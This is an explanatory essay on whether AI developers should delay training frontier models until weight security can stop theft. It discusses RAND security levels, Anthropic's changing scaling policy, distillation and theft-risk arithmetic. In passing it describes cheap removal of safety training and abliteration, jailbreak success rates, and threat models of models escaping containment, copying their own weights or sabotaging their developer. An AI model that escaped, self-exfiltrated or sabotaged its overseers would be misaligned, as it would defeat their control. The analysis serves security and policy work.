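# Refraining from training AI models beyond what a developer can secure

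## The principle and the terms it uses

Because a powerful AI model is worth stealing, some researchers, companies and officials hold that a developer should not create a capability it could not tolerate its adversaries having. The developer should therefore hold back training until its security can protect the resulting model from theft. This principle of restraint concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The adversary might be a criminal gang or a hostile state, and security that would stop a gang may do little against a state.

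The principle has three versions. Under the strictest, the developer does not train the model until the security is ready. Under a looser version, the developer may train the model but must wait to train a more capable successor. The loosest version restricts the model's release but not its training.

Holding back a release (a launch delay) does not stop theft, because the model already sits on the developer's servers and an intruder can copy it before the launch date as well as after. Only a refusal to train, or a refusal to scale further, keeps a dangerous capability from existing. Either one may require a training pause, meaning a stop to a training run or to a whole class of runs, if the developer has already begun. A refusal to scale protects only against models that nobody has built yet, so the current one still needs guarding. A company that says it is "holding back" a model for security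 reasons may mean any of these things, so it is worth checking which.

### Weights and the stages of development

A thief would most want the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into the model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model afterwards costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the fixed structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND thinks that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might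 be able to work it out from them.

People usually state the principle in terms of a model's weights, but the algorithmic ideas behind the model are also worth stealing. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, pointed out in the talk *Security* that these ideas can fit into a couple of lines of code, which makes them even harder to guard than files that run to terabytes. They could still be stolen from a developer that holds back training.

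A model's weights exist during nearly every stage of its development. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on its scores. Staff then use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments. Developers usually release a model through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests over the internet without holding the weights. Some developers publish the weights instead, and nobody can recall them after that. A developer that does so has in effect decided that it can tolerate anyone having the model, so RAND sees no point in guarding particular copies of it.

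A model may become dangerous well before the end of this sequence. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) applied its stricter security standard to models with dangerous abilities at any stage of training, including after pretraining but before they learn to refuse harmful requests. Its reason was that a thief could almost certainly train the refusals away for under 1 per cent of the original training cost. Safety training therefore offers little protection once a model has been stolen, however well it works with customers.

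### Scaling policies and the RAND levels

A scaling policy is a developer's published rules on which safeguards it needs at each level of model capability. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies require the developer to have certain protections in place if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The threshold might be the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the matching protection might be security good enough to defeat organised criminals.

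*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies. METR's December 2025 update found that twelve companies had one. Eleven of the policies covered weight security, the measures to stop people from stealing or tampering with the weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. By METR's count, Amazon, Cohere and xAI had committed to securing weights but had set no conditions for halting development. A policy like theirs may produce good security, but it falls short of the principle because it leaves open what the company will do if its security isn't ready in time.

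Any rule like "train only when security is good enough" needs a way to measure security. The RAND report provides a widely used scale of five levels, based on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts in national security, commercial information security, insider threats and AI. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes |
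|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Top state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind the leading states can mount more than 100 times a year |
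| SL5 | The same top institutions when the target is a top priority | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give precedence |

The levels are cumulative, and each step up is larger than the last. RAND's model system for SL3 has two independent layers of security, the one for SL4 has four and the one for SL5 has eight. RAND describes a system at any of the first four levels as one that can "likely" thwart its attacker, but an SL5 system only as one for which someone could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with what then existed, and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. A year later, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few taking up parts of SL4. Her estimate was informal, and she noted that nobody states these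 things publicly.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed, in some cases fundamentally, about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a developer could never adequately secure a capability that it could not tolerate a leading state having, so the principle would permanently rule out training models with that capability instead of delaying it.

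RAND said explicitly that its security levels connect measures to likely results and do not prescribe which results a company should achieve. A scaling policy sets the level each model needs based on its capabilities. The principle adds that this security must be in place before the model has the capabilities that require it.

### Weight security and containment

People in this field use the word "security" to mean both weight security, which protects the model from theft and sabotage, and containment, which prevents the model from reaching systems it is not authorised to access.

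Weight security fails if an intruder gets an employee's password and copies the weights to a server abroad, even if the model has done nothing. Containment can fail without anyone stealing the weights. For example, a developer might test a model's hacking skills on a closed practice network, and the model might find a gap and break into another company's machines.

The two can also fail together, as when a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. Some protections serve both purposes. RAND's SL4 calls for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, which should slow down both a thief and an escaping model. Thiergart wants security teams to treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat, which would make the two jobs overlap more. She doubts that any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely and values it mainly as a way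 to gain time.

Securing a model's weights and containing the model remain different jobs. RAND limited its report to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a high score on its scale does not guarantee that a developer's test environments will contain a model, and a sound test environment does not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the term "containment risks" more broadly, for every danger that comes from merely possessing a model. Its examples were a stolen model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes by itself during internal use. Only the escape is a containment problem in the narrower sense. Most of the training pauses that developers announced in 2026 followed containment failures, and such pauses are weak evidence that a company would also stop training because its model might be stolen.

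### How the principle entered policy

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 gave the principle an early and fairly strict form. The company committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' capabilities, and said it intended never to train a model whose risks it was not prepared to handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The phrase covers both the strictest reading of the principle, which restricts training, and the loosest, which restricts only deployment. The company has since rewritten the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

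The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The paper surveys what careful developers were doing or might do. It recommends assessing risk before development as well as before release, because a high-risk system can do harm if it leaks or someone steals it. It also advises companies to prepare to pause training runs when a model reaches a risk threshold and the agreed protections are missing. The government presented the paper as a guide to emerging practice and did not make any of it mandatory.

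The paper's most useful contribution may be its distinction between models that are dangerous merely to possess, because the developer may be unable to secure them well enough, and models that pose a serious risk only after a large-scale or irreversible release. The principle applies only to the first kind. For the second, holding back the release would be enough, and a developer that refused to train them for fear of theft would give up their benefits for little gain in safety. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that merely possessing its models of the time posed no significant risk of catastrophe, which put them outside the principle's scope. The principle therefore places no restriction on a developer until someone judges that a coming model will be dangerous to possess, and that judgement has to be made before the model exists.

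In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR criticized the habit of concentrating safety checks just before release. METR argued that this habit makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, because their main risk falls on the consumer, but that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves may steal it, employees may secretly misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR compared this to research on dangerous pathogens and to nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before anyone uses the results.

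METR proposed separate remedies for weight security and containment. To prevent theft, it said companies should "prioritize securing model weights before developing even more powerful models". To guard against misbehaving AI agents and rogue employees, it said they should improve monitoring and control. METR also urged developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do and to avoid building any that their protections cannot handle. It still thought tests before release were necessary.

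METR's statement of the principle is clear about sequence but less exact about the rest. METR says strong security long before release should be required of developers whose AI could potentially automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons. But it gives no test for when a model has reached that point and doesn't specify which RAND level a company should meet. "Prioritize" is also weaker than "do not train until", so a company could endorse the sentence while doing its security work and its next training run at the same time. The recommendation to avoid models that a company's protections cannot handle is firmer and comes closest to the strict reading.

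The reasoning behind the advice is stronger than its wording, and the main argument is in a footnote. METR notes that a company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it off the API, and can also end internal use that turns out to be dangerous. Training is much less reversible. Once a run has produced the weights, stopping the run does not remove the risk, because the weights can still be stolen. The developer could delete them, and under Anthropic's 2023 policy, executives were to consider doing so if a model overshot a threshold during training. But deletion wastes everything spent on the run and does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen.

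## Why the risk of theft begins with training

The argument for holding back training, and not just release, has five steps:

1. A model's weights exist from the first useful checkpoint, which may come months before any customer sees the model.
2. Nobody can recall a stolen copy.
3. A thief can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.
4. Running a model costs far less than training it.
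5. So the limits a developer sets on its customers do not bind a thief, and the developer is exposed from training onwards.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute. Its weakest part is the assumption that a thief can make good use of a stolen model, because that depends on who the thief is.

### Checkpoints and copies

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training, so that a hardware fault doesn't wipe out the whole run. Early checkpoints are nearly worthless, because a model that can barely finish a paragraph can't help a weapons programme. The danger starts later in the run, when the model becomes able to help. Until the developer tests for that ability, it doesn't know the value of the weights it is guarding.

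After the training run, staff make further versions of the model, some of them more dangerous than anything customers will get. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists "helpful-only" models that never learned to refuse, which companies use in safety tests; models that researchers have tuned to bring out dangerous abilities as far as possible; and models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study misbehaviour. Delaying a launch does not protect these models, since most were never meant for release. A thief who takes a released model mostly gets something they could have rented. Banerjee, in the informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks an unreleased model is the one most worth stealing, at least if it speeds up AI research.

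The size of the files gives the defender one advantage. RAND points out that large files make unauthorised copying easier to notice or block, and it expects the files to grow. But the advantage shrinks if copies are kept in less protected places, and Thiergart said in 2025 that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops.

In 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked beyond recovery, citing press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A spy agency would probably not publish a model it stole. Banerjee points out that a state that did so would face diplomatic consequences, and that the developer could identify its own model by training in a hidden response to a secret passphrase. A theft by a state might therefore leave the weights with one new holder instead of with everyone.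 That helps little if the developer was trying to keep the weights from that state in particular. Even if the state promised to delete the files, the developer could not check that it had.

### Removing the refusals

Anthropic's 2023 estimate that a thief could train away a model's refusals for under 1 per cent of the original training cost now looks conservative. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a downloader has the same access to the model as a thief would. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. They trained a small set of added numbers and left the original weights unchanged. Another group got a similar result with only about a hundred examples of bad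 behaviour.

Those models are old, but the cost has not risen much. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, put the price of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. GLM-5.3 is a powerful open-weight model released in 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the unaltered model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. After "abliteration", an edit that removes the model's tendency to refuse, it refused only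 6 per cent of them.

This step in the argument would fail if developers could make refusals that survive tampering. A stolen model would then be no more helpful with bioweapons than the one customers rent, and the case for restraint would be much weaker. Researchers are trying to make removing a safeguard cost about as much as retraining the model, but they are not close. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites attacks that broke leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, reports slightly stronger resistance, with the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstanding several hundred steps of hostile training. Anyone capable of breaking into a frontier developer could easily do either amount of training.

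The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers the partial reply that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards. That is true of people who download a free model for everyday tasks, but it is unlikely to be true of people who steal one. The report also describes a risk that the five-step argument leaves out. Attackers who hold one model's weights may be able to study them for flaws that similar closed models share, so a theft might also weaken the safeguards on models that were not stolen.

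### Whether a thief can run the model

Stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training it, which is large compared with the cost of running it. At the prices RAND gives for GPT-4, one training run costs as much as generating more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

But a price per token reflects the cost of running a model on chips that somebody already has and keeps busy. A frontier model needs many specialised chips just to load, and Tom's Hardware objected to Anthropic's warnings about GLM-5.3, arguing that running an altered copy at a workable level would take enormous computing power. The objection is fair for a thief who wants to replace thousands of researchers with copies of the model, because that would take a large data centre, and only a few states and companies have one to spare. It is weaker for a hacking unit, which needs much less computing power. Tom's Hardware also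 reported that GLM-5.3-Flash, the lighter version of the model, combined known software bugs into a working attack for $20.40 in token charges.

Banerjee similarly argues that a state such as Russia could not sell access to a stolen OpenAI model at a profit, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. That removes one motive for theft but not the dangerous ones, such as building a weapon, which do not depend on competing with OpenAI on price.

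Using stolen weights also takes skill, because the thief needs software to run them. Writing that software from scratch could take a long time if the model is unreleased and has an unusual design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes possession of the weights as giving an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", but deployment seems unlikely to be immediate in such a case. However, Banerjee expects that an intruder who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too. Lack of skill would stop an amateur, who is unlikely to have obtained the weights anyway, but it would probably only delay a state.

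A thief who steals a model's weights and can run them escapes every control that depends on the developer's servers, such as identity checks, regional blocks, monitoring and the power to close an account. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues credit this programme, Project Glasswing, with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached the model on launch day through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. This was a serious lapse, but Anthropic could still cut the group off because it was using the company's servers, whereas it could have done nothing if the group had taken the weights.

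### How the risk adds up over time

The length of exposure matters as well as its start. Suppose a model faces the same small chance of theft in every month, and call this monthly hazard h. Over a very short time dt, the model escapes theft with probability 1 − h·dt. Multiplying together all the short intervals in t months gives e^(−ht) as the chance that nobody steals it in that time, so the probability of theft within t months is

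1 − e^(−ht).

If the hazard is h₁ for t₁ months and then h₂ for t₂ months, the probability of theft over the whole period is 1 − e^(−(h₁t₁ + h₂t₂)).

Suppose a model is worth stealing for 12 months and a security upgrade cuts the monthly risk of theft from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the developer does | Hazard while the model is worth stealing | Probability of theft |
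|---|---|---|
| Trains now and never upgrades | 3% a month for 12 months | about 30% |
| Trains now and finishes the upgrade after 6 months | 3% a month for 6 months, then 0.5% for 6 months | about 19% |
| Finishes the upgrade, then trains | 0.5% a month for 12 months | about 6% |

In this example, a developer that does the security work alongside the training faces about three times the risk of one that waits for the upgrade before training. More than 16 of the 19 percentage points build up in the first six months, before the upgrade is ready, and the upgrade cannot recover weights that have already been stolen. Waiting reduces the risk further if the model's value expires on a fixed date, say because rivals will have something as good by then. A developer that waited six months would then have only six months of exposure left and a risk of about 3 per cent, though it would also have the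 use of the model for only half as long.

The constant hazard is a simplifying assumption. The hazard probably rises as word of a model's abilities gets out and more staff gain access to it. The 3 per cent in the example also combines the risks from very different attackers. Criminals and disgruntled employees might account for 2.5 points, and foreign intelligence services for 0.5. An upgrade that stopped everyone except the intelligence services would then produce exactly the improvement in the table, while doing nothing about the adversary the developer most feared. If a developer could not tolerate a hostile state having a capability, only the hazard from that state matters.

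An intruder may also already be in the developer's network. RAND reports that most advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. If one of them were there during those first six months, upgrading security in month seven might not remove it. A developer that upgrades before training can at least look for intruders while it has no model worth stealing.

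### What is publicly known about theft

The public record is little help in estimating h. In the Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper reported that few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights have come to light.

Other thefts and lapses have come close to the weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to press reports that *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google, a company many people regard as a leader in security, with more than 500 documents on chip design. Besides the contractor incident, Anthropic had two other lapses in spring 2026. A misconfigured website system made information about Mythos Preview public early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of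 Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these incidents is a known theft of weights, but they show that leading developers can lose sensitive information through outsiders, insiders and carelessness. The essay puts such companies at roughly SL3, a level that RAND did not design to stop states.

The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that few have occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of detected thefts would therefore be too low, and least accurate for the most capable attackers.

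Even a record with no thefts would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, again for illustration, that five developers each held weights worth stealing for three years, and that we somehow knew nobody had taken any. At 95 per cent confidence, those 180 developer-months would rule out only a monthly risk of theft above about 1.7 per cent per developer, and a monthly risk of 1.7 per cent still means an 18 per cent chance of theft over a year. So the actual record can't justify confidence that the risk is negligible, or that it is high.

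Developers may hold some of the missing information. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reported that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters. The letters suggest that Congress had no full record of attempted thefts, though they are not evidence that a theft has happened. A developer that estimates its own risk of theft from public cases is also working from an incomplete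 record.

### Distillation and stolen methods

A dangerous capability can also reach an adversary without theft of the weights, the only route considered so far. It could therefore spread even if the developer secured its weights perfectly.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of requests. The technique is common and often legitimate. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that six Chinese companies were using it in breach of American developers' terms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies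 got round regional blocks through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams to keep costs down. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and say it has made building a frontier model much quicker and cheaper for them.

The warning deserves weight because the agencies presumably have information that outsiders don't, but not all of its details are reliable. The agencies say that DeepSeek did its distilling between late 2024 and mid-2025, for models including R1, which came out in early 2025. But they list GPT-5 among the models it copied from, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. A token count also doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from distillation rather than its maker's own work.

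Distillation and theft call for nearly opposite defences. A distiller needs the target model to answer its requests, so controls on customers are at least partly effective. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes controls that the agencies recommend, such as watching for accounts that run nonstop or quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. A launch delay stops a distiller who has no other way to reach the model, though it is useless against a thief. Strong weight security doesn't prevent distillation, because the distiller never touches the weights.

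A rival may also reach the same capability largely by its own efforts. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues found the two comparable at building complete cyberattacks without human help. In a test of attacks on Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic sells a competing product and stands to benefit from alarm about Chinese models, but the US government's own AI testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. None of these accounts attributes the result to stolen weights. Help Net Security reports that Z.AI had distilled two other American models by mid-2026, chiefly to improve its model's step-by-step reasoning, but it is unclear how much that contributed to the hacking ability.

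If a capability is free to download five months after it first appears, the weights are worth stealing for about five months rather than the twelve used in the earlier arithmetic. At a hazard of 3 per cent a month, the chance of theft in that time is about 14 per cent. A security upgrade that takes six months would arrive after the weights had stopped being worth protecting, so the developer would have to choose between accepting the whole 14 per cent risk and giving up its head start. One five-month gap doesn't establish how long other capabilities will stay scarce, and it would be rash to assume that help with biological weapons will spread on the same schedule as skill at hacking. Still, restraint helps most where others are unlikely to reach the capability soon by themselves.

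The other route is stealing research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights helped halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. They are compact and scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The report identifies 44 ways to get at them, and the experts consulted for it thought that attackers at every level of capability could feasibly exploit human failings, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference.

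Stolen weights give a thief one model, which will become outdated, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but would have gained a lasting advantage in building models. A criminal gang could do little with such a secret except sell it. A state with its own AI industry might prefer it to the weights. Such a state could also steal the method without waiting for the developer's next big training run, since researchers usually work out a new method on smaller models first.

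## How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. From the first version until February 2026, it promised to stop training certain models if it could not protect their weights. Since then, it has promised to delay development only in situations that depend on its competitors.

### What Anthropic first promised

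In the early versions, Anthropic called the package of safeguards that each capability threshold required an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The models of the time came under ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need ASL-3. (These levels are Anthropic's own, and ASL-4 is not the same thing as RAND's SL4.)

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model could trigger ASL-3 if it could help make dangerous weapons or showed an early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the threshold, so that it could stop in time. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The policy's October 2024 version replaced the number with informal estimates. This weakened the pause, because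 a company that can't tell how close it is to a threshold may pass it before realizing it should have stopped.

The 2024 version also made self-copying a reason for more testing instead of an automatic trigger, and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. After a further revision in March 2025, the rules on weight security looked like this:

| Capability | Security the model would need |
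|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| Full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Substantial help for the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 (expected) |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | ASL-4 at least |

ASL-3 security had to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups of similar skill, because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would add little to what such attackers could already do. ASL-4 security would have to stop states, but Anthropic never described it in any detail. It promised only to do so before training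 a model that required that security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready. None of the changes Anthropic had logged since October 2024 affected this part. The company could first use a stopgap that gave the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no stopgap was adequate, it would delete the weights. It also would not train another model of equal or greater capability, so it would compare any new model with the old one during pretraining and pause the run if the new one became as capable.

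This pause depended only on security against theft, so Anthropic could resume training once it had ASL-3 security, even if its safeguards against misuse by customers were unfinished. But in practice the rule was closer to the looser version of the principle than to the strict one, because the first model to cross a threshold could exist before the security was ready, and only later models had to wait.

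The rule left Anthropic some discretion. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a stopgap was good enough, and Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to go further than a stopgap. Since October 2024, a footnote had also made the promise partly conditional by allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk.

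### ASL-3 and the insider exemption

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. It could no longer rule out that the model could give significant help with weapons, though it had not established that it could. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

This was the first real test of the rule, and in one respect Anthropic did more than the evidence strictly required. But it formally moved to ASL-3 at the model's launch rather than before training. The version of the policy that took effect on 14 May still placed all of Anthropic's models under ASL-2, and by then the company must have had the weights of Opus 4. The weights may have had better protection than ASL-2 required. When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, it said many of the controls were already in place. The plans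 included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

The 14 May version also narrowed the range of thieves ASL-3 had to stop. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Now it excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

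Anthropic defended the exemption by considering the harm each threshold was meant to prevent. For weapons, it feared large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely than theft to cause that. It argued that the few employees who could steal the model would not change the risk much. For automated research, it feared that an AI system would sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without any theft.

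The argument about weapons is incomplete, because a single employee who took the weights could publish them, and people who could never have stolen the model could then use it. A criminal gang, which ASL-3 was supposed to stop, could also bribe or threaten somebody with access. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on such a theft being unlikely, as well as on few people being able to commit it. It may well be unlikely, but RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so after the change ASL-3 required less than SL3 in this respect.

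It is also unclear how the exemption applies to partner companies whose machines run the models. A technician there might be able to handle the hardware without authorised access to the weights, and it isn't clear from Anthropic's definitions whether the exemption would apply to that person. The policy did require Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard in partners' facilities.

Anthropic changed the security requirement days before it had to meet it, when the requirement could have delayed a launch. Critics saw this as lowering a standard, while Anthropic called it a minor revision to a footnote. The reasons Anthropic gave would have been just as good in October 2024, when it rewrote the standard, so the timing suggests that in May 2025 it could not yet show adequate protection against these insiders. But it may instead have read its own requirements more closely because it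 was about to certify that it met them.

### The two columns of version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. It said in the announcement that it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also complained that the American government now favoured competitiveness over safety rules, and it doubted that one company could meet the higher security levels alone. It cited, for example, RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible".

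The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the old policy called for at least ASL-4 at its highest thresholds, and Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 as something short of SL5. The company acknowledged that it could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to comply with, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It did not explain why it could not have set standards that were demanding but achievable.

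Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It justifies the split as a response to a collective-action problem, in which a careful developer that stops alone may let careless ones set the pace. The two lists differ most on the security of model weights.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
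|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Research projects on extreme security; central records of all critical development work, which AI checks for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on insiders, up to the chief executive |

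(A fourth threshold, for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, doesn't call for protection against theft.)

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the least dangerous of these abilities. For the other two, it recommends SL4 for everyone but does not promise to reach it. Its plan for a model that could automate AI research commits it to "moonshot" research on security, which it could complete without securing anything. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed security against attacks by states before it could train such a model.

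Even the security level in the industry column may be too low. At the automated-research threshold, a developer should be able to argue that stealing its model would not help even users backed by the leading states to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 protects only against those states' standard operations, and a model that could automate AI research seems an obvious target for their top-priority operations, which require SL5. In 2025 Anthropic expected that this threshold might require more than ASL-4.

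The recommended level of security also depends on politics. Developers would match their security to the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, and members of the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. If the United States and China both joined such a regime, which does not yet exist, the recommended level could fall a long way.

### When Anthropic would still delay

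Version 3.0 removed the rule that missing security was enough by itself to stop training, so the common summary that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause is fair for that rule. But an appendix to the new policy keeps a promise to delay "AI development and deployment" in two situations, and describes a third in which the company would try to improve without necessarily delaying.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
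|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, along the lines of its industry recommendations | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has done so |
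| A competitor adopts a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead is the closest remaining commitment to the original one. If only Anthropic had a model that could automate AI research, it would have to argue convincingly that nobody could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, which it says would probably require SL4. Until it could make that argument, it would have to delay training as well as release.

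But the delay uses up the lead on which the promise depends. If Anthropic stops and its nearest rival carries on, the lead shrinks by a month every month, so the promise can bind only until the lead falls below the smallest that Anthropic would call significant. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at hacking after about five months. If Anthropic's lead were that long, and two months were the smallest significant lead, Anthropic would have to wait at most three months. If SL4 took longer than that to build, the obligation would lapse before the work was finished. These figures are illustrative, since a lead in automated research might be longer or shorter than a lead in hacking, and Anthropic doesn't define "significant".

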